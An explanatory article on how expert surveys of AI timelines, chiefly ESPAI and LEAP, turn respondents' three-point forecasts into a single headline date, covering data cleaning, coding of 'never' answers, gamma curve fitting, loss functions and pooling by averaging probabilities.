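# Turning individual forecasts into one date in expert surveys of AI timelines

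## What respondents answer and what the published curve shows

Expert surveys of AI timelines ask people who work on artificial intelligence when machines will match or surpass human performance. Each respondent gives a few numbers, which the surveyors combine into a single curve of probability against time. They usually quote a single date from that curve. The longest-running series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run with collaborators since 2016. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), roughly meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task.

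The HLMI forecast of 2047 was calculated from the answers of 1,714 people, who each gave three numbers. About half of them gave years, and some of those may well have typed "24", which means 2047 when counted from 2023. The other half gave only percentages. Grace and colleagues turned each person's three numbers into a curve, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. Anyone relying on the date needs to know how much of it comes from the respondents' answers and how much from the way the curves were made and averaged.

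### One person's forecast

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10%. The respondent therefore assigns 40% to years 5 to 20, 40% to years 20 to 50, and the remaining 10% to anything later.

Plot the probability against the year and the result is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve giving, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. If T is the number of years until HLMI arrives, the CDF is

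F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

and this respondent has supplied three points on it: F(5) = 0.10, F(20) = 0.50 and F(50) = 0.90. The curve can flatten but it can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It is steepest where the respondent thinks arrival likeliest. Here it climbs by about 2.7 percentage points a year between years 5 and 20, and by only 1.3 points a year over the thirty years after that, so the forecast has a long tail to the right.

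The same curve can be read from probability to year. The year by which a forecast gives a stated probability is called a quantile, and the 50% quantile is called the median year. For someone answering in October 2023, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles in the example are 2028, 2043 and 2073. This respondent thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2043, with a 10% chance that it arrives before 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2073. A median year of 2043 therefore does not mean that they expect HLMI to arrive around 2043.

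The example is close to real data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found in the raw 2023 answers that the median replies were 5, 20 and 50 years when the surveyors asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years of HLMI. Those are medians of three separate questions, so perhaps nobody gave exactly those three answers. Replies also varied widely. For the 50% question, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50.

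### Two ways of asking for the same curve

Surveyors can collect points on a CDF from either direction. In the fixed-probabilities framing they name probabilities and ask for years. In the fixed-years framing they name years and ask for probabilities. This is how the example respondent would answer the 2023 HLMI question under each:

| Framing | The surveyors supply | The respondent supplies |
|---|---|---|
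| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20, 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20, 40 years | about 24%, 50%, 80% |

The 24% and the 80% are approximate because three points do not determine a curve. The answers 5, 20 and 50 imply only that the probability is between 10% and 50% at 10 years and between 50% and 90% at 40 years. A smooth curve through the three points passes near 24% and 80%, but a respondent who expects, say, a burst of progress in year 8 could give the same three answers and hold a different probability at 10 years.

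In the first ESPAI survey, the surveyors asked about 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. By 2023, they used 10, 20 and 50 years for most milestones, and 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues took the fixed-probabilities framing from earlier surveys about HLMI and the fixed-years framing from the psychological literature on forecasting. They described the two as logically equivalent apart from sampling different points on the curve, but found that respondents give later dates under the fixed-years framing. The literature gave no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate forecasts, so they used both and averaged. Later waves did the same. The surveyors assign each person one framing at random and use it for the whole questionnaire to avoid confusion.

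As Adamczewski points out, respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curve that analysts later drew from those numbers. They therefore had no chance to object if it misrepresented their view of 2035.

### What the event is

Under the full 2023 wording, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveyors told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as in jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. They also asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. So 2047 is an estimate of when machines could reach this standard if research continues largely undisturbed, not of when employers will have replaced their staff.

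A separate, smaller group of 774 people in 2023 answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is the point at which that is true of every occupation. This question kept the exclusion for intrinsically human advantages and the instruction about feasibility, but omitted the sentence about science continuing undisrupted. Unlike the larger group, these respondents first gave forecasts for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen.

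In the 2023 results, the pooled chance of HLMI reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, while for FAOL the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116. The 50% dates were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The definitions suggest the dates should be close, because an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Even before any choice of statistical method, the date reported for "human-level AI" can therefore shift by about seventy years depending on which of the two events is quoted.

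### From answers to a date

Between the text fields and the published year lie five steps.

1. **Clean.** The analysts decide what to do with answers that cannot be points on a CDF, such as a 90% year that comes before the 50% year, and with respondents who think the event may never happen.
2. **Fit.** They draw a complete curve for each respondent from the three points. In ESPAI this has been a gamma distribution, a right-skewed distribution on positive times, set by two numbers called shape and scale.
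3. **Pool.** They combine the individual curves into one. The ESPAI rule is the mean of probabilities: at each year, take every respondent's probability and average them.
4. **Merge framings.** They bring together people who answered differently worded questions. ESPAI's analysts combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups but publish HLMI and FAOL separately.
5. **Report.** They read one or more years off the pooled curve and choose which of them to put in the abstract.

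Adamczewski explains that the second step is needed because an answer of "20 years" and an answer of "30%" can't be averaged. An analyst can read off both people's probabilities for the same year only after each has a full curve. Comparing fixed-years answers across waves also takes a curve, because "within ten years" meant by 2026 to someone answering in 2016 and by 2033 to someone answering in 2023.

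Written out, with F₁ to Fₙ for the n fitted curves, the pooled curve is

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the t at which F̄(t) = 0.5. This fixes what the height of the published curve shows, which is an average of many people's probabilities. A height of 50% at 2047 would come out if every respondent thought the chance by 2047 was even. It would equally come out if half of them were nearly certain HLMI would have arrived by then and the other half nearly certain it would not. The curve alone cannot separate those cases, and something like the split one does occur in the data: when Adamczewski plotted the individual FAOL probabilities for 2080 and for 2100, they fell into one large cluster near zero and another near one. The HLMI answers disagree widely too, but without that sharp division into two camps.

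### Three things called "the median"

In reports of these surveys, "median" can refer to three different quantities. An invented panel of three people, including Respondent A from the example above, shows how they differ.

| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 200 |

One person's median year is a property of that person's own forecast. A's is 20 years, B's is 30 and C's is 100.

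The median person's answer is the middle one when the replies to a single question are sorted, so finding it requires no curves. For the 50% question, the replies are 20, 30 and 100 years, so the median is 30 years.

The 50% point of the pooled curve does depend on them. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that straight lines join each person's points, starting from zero probability today. At 41 years from now, A's curve is at 78%, B's at 65% and C's at 8%. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 41 years from now, which is eleven years later than the middle answer and which none of the three gave. C accounts for most of the difference. The middle answer depends only on C being later than B, whereas C's low probabilities pull down the whole averaged curve.

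In the 2023 survey, the headline date of 2047 is the year when a pooled curve, made by taking means, reaches 50%. The median respondent's answer was different and depended on the framing. Among respondents asked for years, the median answer to the 50% question was 20 years, or 2043. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answer was only 30% for 20 years ahead and reached 50% at 40 years ahead, or 2063. A journalist could accurately cite either 2043 or 2063 as the date by which the median AI researcher expects even odds of HLMI. The date usually cited is 2047, which was not the median researcher's answer under either framing.

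The survey papers themselves use "median" in more than one sense, so the senses are easy to confuse. In Grace and colleagues' account of the 2016 survey, the median dates for AI milestones come from pooled curves, as the statistical notes state. A page later, the paper gives a "median probability" of 10% that AI vastly outperforms humans within two years of HLMI, which is the middle respondent's answer. Secondary accounts then drop the distinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a "median estimate" of about 2054, from the December 2024 ESPAI wave, for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind. That could mean either the typical researcher's even-odds year or the year when an average of curves crossed 50%, and someone scoring the forecast would want to know which.

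### Where the procedure came from

The standard method dates from the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied. The team fitted a gamma CDF to each person's three points by least squares, choosing the shape and scale that minimized the squared errors, and then averaged the curves into a mixture. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within 9. The curve for FAOL reached 50% at 122 years.

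AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778, after widening the invitation from two publication venues to six. The questions and the method of combining answers stayed almost identical. In 2023 they also used this method to date 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model, each from about 250 people's answers. There is a good argument for keeping the method the same, because a new way of averaging then can't explain why the pooled HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But consistency doesn't show that either date was a good summary of what respondents thought.

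Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers again in 2019 but reworded many items, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts warns in *2022 expert survey on progress in AI* that, because of these changes, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 results.

Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a fourth round had taken place in 2024. The results have since come out under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The announcement gives neither an HLMI date nor a method of aggregation. The missing method matters more than it would have for earlier rounds, because AI Impacts by then had several to choose from. Adamczewski reported in 2024 that the organisation planned to analyse future rounds with the code written for the reanalysis. That code can run the 2016 method or use a different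 family of curves, a different pooling rule, or a single forecast that combines HLMI with FAOL. Comparing a date from the 2024 round with 2047 therefore requires knowing which of those settings produced it.

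## Cleaning the answers, and what to do with "never"

Analysts have to repair or delete timelines survey answers that can't be read as forecasts. A respondent might give HLMI a 60% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20, fill in only two of three boxes, or write a sentence where a number belongs.

Grace and colleagues list their deletions in an appendix. The counts cover every question about when a milestone will be reached, from HLMI to the narrow tasks.

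| Reason for deleting an answer | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall as time passes | 555 (206 people) | 92 (38 people) |
| Probabilities sum to 100, and the person gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 117 (67 people) | 27 (16 people) |
| No numeric probability | 21 | 6 |
| No numeric year | 95 | 15 |
| Incomplete | 568 (185 people) | 79 (36 people) |
| Answers before deletions | 17,793 | 5,218 |

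If no answer appears in two rows, the deletions remove 7.6% of the answers in 2023 and 4.2% in 2022. The counts are a little unreliable. A later passage in the same appendix gives the number of people with falling probabilities in 2023 as 196, only 7 of whom also gave answers summing to 100.

The rule about sums is the least obvious of these. Suppose someone in the fixed-years framing answers 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years. These answers form a valid CDF with a median 50 years away. But they add up to 100%, so the respondent may have been giving a separate probability for each period, with 20% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 50% for the thirty after that. The cumulative probabilities would then be 20%, 50% and 100%, and the median would be only 20 years away. Grace and colleagues delete such an answer only if the same person gave falling probabilities on another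 question, which suggests a lasting misunderstanding. Anyone who made the mistake but always gave rising probabilities stays in the data, with a later forecast than they intended.

If the HLMI question lost the same 7.6% of answers as the survey as a whole, restoring them would put the headline date between roughly 2045 and 2056, compared with 2047 now. The pooled curve would stand at 53.8% in 2047, instead of 50%, if every deleted answer were a firm "yes, by 2047", and at 46.2% if every one were a firm "no". Adamczewski gives the curve's 20%, 50% and 80% points as 2031, 2047 and 2110, and straight lines between those points turn the two extremes into dates. Real mistakes would not all lean one way, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

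The analysts repaired some answers instead of deleting them. They changed "<20" to 20. Some people typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years, so the analysts subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. An answer of 2033, which would otherwise have put HLMI in the year 4056, became 10. The rule would wrongly change an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477, but neither number has much effect on the curve for this century.

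Other surveys drop answers for different reasons. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) kept 296 of the 524 responses to their 2019 survey. Of the 228 they dropped, 214 had no answers to the forecasting questions, only 12 had probabilities that did not rise, and 2 had unintelligible text.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its survey form rejects out-of-range values and quantiles in the wrong order, though respondents can sometimes edit a forecast after the check (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The analysts then move any remaining out-of-range values to the nearest limit and remove forecasts whose quantiles are still out of order. They also overrule some answers that are formally valid but impossible in context, such as a forecast that the best AI score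 on a mathematics benchmark in 2030 will be lower than the score already achieved. These corrections affect less than 1% of forecasts. Over the first three waves, LEAP also removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public for low effort, defined as averaging under 15 minutes per survey and under 10 words per written explanation.

### "Never" as an answer

"Never" is a valid forecast, and a strong one, but it doesn't correspond to any year, and surveyors have disagreed about how to handle it.

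For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which machines able to do most human professions would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a separate "never" box. Two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages.

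So at least 21 people, about one in eight, thought the chance would reach 50% but never 90%. Their curves level off between those two values.

Leaving out the 28 "never" answers also changes what the published 90% date means. The median of 2075 covers only the 142 answers that named a year, assuming everyone who didn't tick the "never" box named one. If the 28 are counted as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest. That date can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later.

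Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, did not include a "never" box in their 2018 survey of conference attendees. They read any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and discarded it, and some respondents confirmed in comments that they meant this. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one such answer. All fifteen did so for AI that can do 99% of human tasks, but only five did so for AI that can do 50% of them. Discarding these answers therefore removes the most responses from the most ambitious milestone, which is closest to HLMI.

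ESPAI keeps these people in. In 2022 the analysts replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. In 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years. Take five invented replies to a 50% question, 10, 20, 30 and 60 years and one "never":

| Treatment of "never" | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 30 | 25 |
| Use the largest other answer (ESPAI 2022) | 36 | 30 |
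| Use 100,000,000 (ESPAI 2023) | 20,000,024 | 30 |

The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same under both ESPAI codings. The mean is useless under the 2023 coding. Under the 2022 coding, it depends on the largest number any other respondent entered, although it looks sensible.

The 2023 data show the same pattern. In Adamczewski's tables of the answers, the mean reply for the 90% year of HLMI is 457,000 years and the median is 50. Four entries of 100,000,000 among some 870 replies would produce that mean. For FAOL, the mean 90% year is about a million years, which four such entries among roughly 390 replies would produce. So very few respondents seem to have entered "never" in ESPAI.

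These absurd means don't distort the published date, because ESPAI averages probabilities rather than years. A respondent who answers "never" to all three questions normally gets a curve that stays near zero for many centuries. That curve adds almost nothing to the average in 2047, whether "never" is replaced with 10,000 years or 100,000,000. Grace and colleagues report that the value they chose made little difference to their analysis. The 2022 rule would distort the curve only if the largest other answer were low. If no other answer exceeded 60 years, for example, a respondent who meant "never" would be counted as expecting HLMI within 60 years.

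### Curves that level off

The coding works less well for someone who thinks HLMI may never happen but isn't sure. Suppose a respondent gives 10% within 20 years, 50% within 60, and "never" for 90%. They might believe that the chance levels off at 70%. A gamma CDF can't represent that belief, because it approaches 100% over time whatever its shape and scale. The least-squares fit therefore passes through the first two points and misses the third, reaching 90% after about 135 years and 99% after about 230.

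Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a gamma curve rules out the possibility that HLMI never arrives, though respondents may see some chance of that. They suspect that this partly explains why their pooled curve is so steep, and they advise caution about its far end.

A pooled curve behaves differently when the doubters are certain. Let a share s of respondents believe that the event will never happen, so that their probability is zero in every year, and let H(t) be the average curve of everyone else. The mean of probabilities is then

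F̄(t) = s · 0 + (1 − s) · H(t) ≤ 1 − s

because H(t) can't exceed 1. If a quarter of respondents mean "never", the pooled curve can't rise above 75%, however confident the rest are. The 50% date also moves, to the year when H(t) = 0.5 / (1 − s). With s at 10% the others must average 55.6% before the pooled curve reaches 50%. With s at 25% they must average 66.7%. Once s passes one half, there is no 50% date at all.

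This matters more when the curve is flatter near 50%. Suppose 5% of respondents meant "never" and the analysis missed them all. The curve for the other respondents would then have to reach 52.6% for the whole group to reach 50%. For HLMI, a straight line between the 50% and 80% points puts that five or six years after 2047. The FAOL date is far more sensitive. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL curve reached 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843, or about 24 years for each percentage point. The same 5% could therefore delay the FAOL date by up to about 60 years. Both delays are upper limits if the curves flatten steadily after 50%.

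The size of s is hard to estimate, and it seems to depend on whether the form offers "never" as an answer. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants chose from a list of periods for when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41% chose "never". Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a similar multiple-choice survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, in which 25% of responding Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said "never" to superintelligence. Both surveys asked different people about different events than ESPAI did, so the form does not explain the whole gap between 41% and the at most 1–2% in ESPAI. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents were inconsistent within the same questionnaire.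 On a list of research approaches, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", while only 4.1% ticked "never" as the date for a 50% chance.

Half of ESPAI's respondents got the fixed-years framing, which gave them no way to say "never". The closest they could come was to answer 0% for all three years. In Adamczewski's tables, at least 15% or so of them gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Some may have meant "never" and others "in about a century", but their answers don't show which, and the gamma curve fitted to them has to rise to 100% eventually. The published FAOL date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, so for these respondents the part of the curve that matters comes from the fitting routine rather than their answers.

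### Asking whether and when

The simplest remedy is to ask two questions: how likely is the event to happen at all, and if it does happen, when? The second answer is a curve that really should reach 100%, and the first says how far to scale it down. If A is the event's happening at all (or before some cut-off date), then for any year t up to the cut-off

P(T ≤ t) = P(A) × P(T ≤ t given A)

LEAP did this in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then forecast the year this will happen, assuming it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms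 a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

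Multiplying the experts' numbers by 0.8 gives the unconditional chances:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, not 2050. An unconditional 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. The institute's own heading includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily take for the unconditional date. The remaining 20% isn't the chance of "never", since it includes everyone's chance of AGI after 2100. The 2057 date also isn't for the same event as ESPAI's 2047, because LEAP's question excludes physical work and requires a majority of panelists to agree.

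The 2057 figure is also only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of its coming by 2050, if it comes, at 30%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own unconditional chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be too low instead. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median avoids the problem.

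## Fitting a distribution to each respondent's three answers

After data cleaning, each respondent has three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst who cares about only one question under one framing can report these answers as they are, and Adamczewski thinks this may be preferable because it adds no assumptions. But the analyst needs a full curve to merge the two framings, compare waves, or find the probability for a year that no question mentioned.

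Even in the fixed-years framing, where everyone gives probabilities, the furthest year is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it for consistency. Because the years differ, the furthest answers for HLMI and FAOL can be compared only after a curve is fitted to each person's answers.

Another reason to fit a full curve, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that scorers can then give credit for near misses. Suppose someone thinks an event will probably happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. The forecast was nearly right, but it looks bad if judged only on the single date. A full curve also includes a probability for 14 July, which the scorer can take into account.

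The drawback is that a full curve includes probabilities the respondent never gave. In ESPAI, the gamma distribution determines the curve's shape between the three answers and after the last one.

### The gamma curve

A gamma CDF has the formula

F(t; k, θ) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du

where t is the number of years from the survey, k is the shape and θ is the scale, in years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%.

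The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the wait until the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The shape determines how the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, changes over time. With a shape of 1, that chance stays constant. With a shape below 1, it falls over time. With a shape above 1, it starts near zero and rises, which gives an S-curve. A larger shape also makes the forecast narrower relative to its median wait. The average wait is the shape times the scale, k × θ.

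A gamma distribution with a whole-number shape describes the total wait for that many random events, one after another. With shape 2 and scale 94, for example, it describes the wait for two successive breakthroughs, each arriving at random after an average of 94 years.

Grace and colleagues introduced the gamma fit in their paper on the 2016 survey, and later waves kept it. Adamczewski notes that none of the earlier analyses justified the choice, and knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions here. The gamma is convenient because it puts no probability in the past, allows a long right tail, and has only two parameters. If researchers thought of HLMI as a fixed number of breakthroughs away, that would be a real argument for using it, but their three answers can't show whether they do.

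For each respondent, the analysts look for the shape and scale that minimise

S(k, θ) = (F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the years that go with them. This is least squares applied to probabilities. The formula is the same under both framings, because a year and a probability make a point on the curve whichever of the two the respondent supplied.

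### Matching three answers with two numbers

Respondent A gave 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma distribution with shape 1.6 and scale 15.4 gives 9.5%, 50.6% and 89.7% at those years, all within a percentage point of the respondent's answers. Shape 1.5 with scale 17 fits nearly as well, giving 10.1%, 49.8% and 88.3%. The answers therefore determine the curve more tightly than they determine its shape or scale parameter.

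A's three answers happen to fit a gamma distribution fairly well, but not every set of answers will, because a gamma has only two parameters. The ratios between the answers are a quick way to check the fit. Changing the scale multiplies all of a gamma's quantiles by the same amount, so the ratios between them depend only on the shape. A's 50% year is 4 times the 10% year, which requires a shape of about 1.5. A's 90% year is 2.5 times the 50% year, which requires a shape of about 1.7. Those shapes are close enough to use one curve for all three answers.

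Suppose someone answers 10, 20 and 150 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. These answers are reasonable, since the respondent might think that current methods will probably succeed in about two decades, but that the field could be stuck for a very long time if they don't. No gamma distribution comes close to all three answers, because the ratio of 2 between the 50% and 10% years requires a shape parameter of about 4.5, while the ratio of 7.5 between the 90% and 50% years requires one of about 0.4.

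A gamma distribution through the 10% and 50% answers reaches 90% near year 35, but the respondent's 90% answer was year 150. By year 150 the curve is indistinguishable from 100%. The least-squares fit is nearly the same, so it also leaves out the 10% chance the respondent gave to a delay beyond year 150.

This happens because squared error limits the penalty for missing an outer answer in one direction. Where the respondent said 90%, the fitted curve can be at most 10 points too high, since probabilities stop at 100%, so the penalty for overshooting is at most 0.1², or 0.01. The same limit applies to undershooting a stated 10%. At a stated 50%, the curve can be off by up to 50 points in either direction, for a penalty of up to 0.25. When the curve can't fit all three answers, the total error is often smallest when it misses an outer answer completely.

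### What Adamczewski found in the fits

Adamczewski's reanalysis (AI Impacts, 2024) shows the same pattern in real answers. It plots nine respondents from the fixed-probabilities group, chosen to represent the worse half of the fits. The median fit is acceptable, but somewhere past the 67th percentile the curves pass close to two of the points and drift away from the third. In two of the worst examples, they go exactly through two points and miss the third. The missed point is always the 10% or 90% answer. The fixed-years answers show similar problems.

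One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma distribution fitted to that person's answers gives 99.98%. The difference is large when measured in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the fitted odds are about 7,000 to 1 (99.98% is slightly rounded down). Adamczewski puts the ratio between them at 777, which would be enough to turn a 50% chance into more than 99.8%. Measured by this ratio, more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

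The proposed remedy is to change the loss function, the formula that says how bad a miss is. Adamczewski recommends log loss:

L(k, θ) = −Σ [ p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t)) ]

with the sum running over the three answers. For each answer this is smallest when F(t) equals p, as with squared error, but the penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100% at a point where the respondent was less certain. Compare fitting 60% where someone said 50% with fitting 99.98% where someone said 90%. Squared error treats the two misses as equally bad. Measured from the best achievable value, log loss makes the second about 27 times worse.

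There is a good argument for log loss, but a gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly under any loss. For the invented answers of 10, 20 and 150 years, the log-loss fit has a shape of about 0.8 and a scale of about 70. It allows for a long delay, giving 92% by year 150. But it gives only 35% by year 20, where the respondent said 50%, and so moves that person's median from year 20 to year 35. The squared-error fit is better for finding the respondent's median year, because it gets that year right.

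### Errors in years

The miss can also be measured along the other axis. Murphy and colleagues do this for LEAP. They fit the quantile function Q, which is the CDF read from probability to outcome, by minimising

(Q(p₁) − y₁)² + (Q(p₂) − y₂)² + (Q(p₃) − y₃)²

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the outcomes that the panelist gave. In the first three waves, these outcomes were mostly amounts at a stated date, such as investment in AI or a benchmark score, rather than arrival years. LEAP uses a gamma when the amount has a limit on one side only, and a beta distribution, which lives between two limits, when it has one on both.

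Applied to arrival dates, this changes which answer gets lost. A miss of ten years now costs the same whether it occurs at year 10 or year 150, so the fit stays close to large answers and can be careless about small ones. Here is what each method does with 10, 20 and 150 years, using a gamma throughout:

| Method | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 150 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
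| Respondent's own answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 20 |
| Squared error in probabilities (as in ESPAI) | 10% | 50% | almost 100% | 20 |
| Log loss | 21% | 35% | 92% | 35 |
| Squared error in years (as in LEAP) | 37% | 49% | 90% | 21 |

The fit in years stays close to the 150-year answer but misses the 10-year one, putting the 10% year about six months after the survey when the person said ten years. Each of the three methods is valid on its own terms. They disagree because the gamma family doesn't suit this person's answers, and each method puts the resulting error on different answers.

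LEAP's usual questions ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which are closer together than ESPAI's, so misfits this extreme should be less common. But the narrower range leaves half of each panelist's probability outside the quartiles, where the fitted family determines how that probability is spread. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails for this reason.

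### Curves that go through every answer

A distribution with two parameters generally can't match three points exactly, so Adamczewski used more flexible curves, which the reanalysis calls flexible distributions. They use interpolation, which draws a smooth line through given points, to match any number of CDF points exactly. They can have a lower limit, an upper limit, both or neither. Adamczewski knows of no standard three-parameter distribution that can pass through any three valid points. The generalised gamma, which adds a third parameter to the ordinary gamma, apparently can't, although Adamczewski found this by experiment and has no proof.

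Matching the answers may seem too obvious a requirement to need defending, yet it does rest on a view about what the answers are.

A respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years may have meant "soon", "a couple of decades" and "a lifetime", so a curve that misses those numbers slightly still represents their view. The case for an exact fit is much stronger when a respondent answered 150 years and the fitted curve gives 35.

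The main drawback is that the algorithm is proprietary. Adamczewski's code calls a paid service, MakeDistribution, to build the curves. The public repository stores the service's responses, so anyone can rerun the 2023 analysis and inspect the curves it used. But outsiders can't check how the method chooses a path between the points, or apply it to a new wave without the service. Published alternatives include monotone cubic interpolation, which also produces a curve that goes through every point and never falls, but needs a separate rule for the curve after the last point.

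### Past the last answer

Even if a distribution fits a respondent's three answers exactly, the answers don't determine its shape after the last one, which is often where the date for FAOL falls.

In the fixed-years framing, the median answers for FAOL in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These medians come from three separate questions, but if one person had given all three answers, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 94 years would fit them almost exactly, giving 0.5%, 2.0% and 10.0%. It reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. A strict least-squares fit is closer to the 0% answer and reaches 50% sooner, after about 150 years.

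The respondent gave no probability for any year after 2073, and other families of distributions fit the answers just as well. A Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the time until a part fails, can pass exactly through the 2% and 10% points. So can a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

| Family, fitted through 2% at year 20 and 10% at year 50 | 50% year | Chance by year 93 |
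|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 142 | 28% |
| Gamma | 158 | 26% |
| Log-normal | 229 | 22% |

The 50% years differ by 87 years, and the answers give no reason to prefer one over another. They differ because each family implies a different pattern in the yearly chance of FAOL, given that it hasn't happened yet. In this Weibull the yearly chance keeps rising, in the gamma it rises towards about 1.1% a year, and in the log-normal it eventually falls. A respondent could hold any of these views, but no question in the survey would reveal which.

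At least half of the fixed-years group is in this position for FAOL, since the median answer for 50 years ahead was only 10%. Estimating a date is even harder for people who answered 0% for all three years, because any curve that stays near zero for fifty years fits their answers almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% in year 200 or year 2,000. Least squares can't reliably distinguish between those curves, so the result can depend on where the optimiser starts and when it stops.

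### Why the pooled date barely moves

Adamczewski tried many variations and found that the published dates don't depend heavily on the fit. Switching from squared error to log loss had hardly any effect on the 2023 aggregate curves, and replacing the gamma with exact-fit curves had only slightly more. Weibull and generalised gamma fits, each tried with both loss functions, also made little difference, and no choice of family had a dramatic effect.

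Adamczewski's tentative explanation is that most of the fits were already acceptable. Some of the errors lean in one direction, but in most cases about 80% of all errors are quite close to zero. Adamczewski acknowledges that this doesn't fully explain why the effect is so small.

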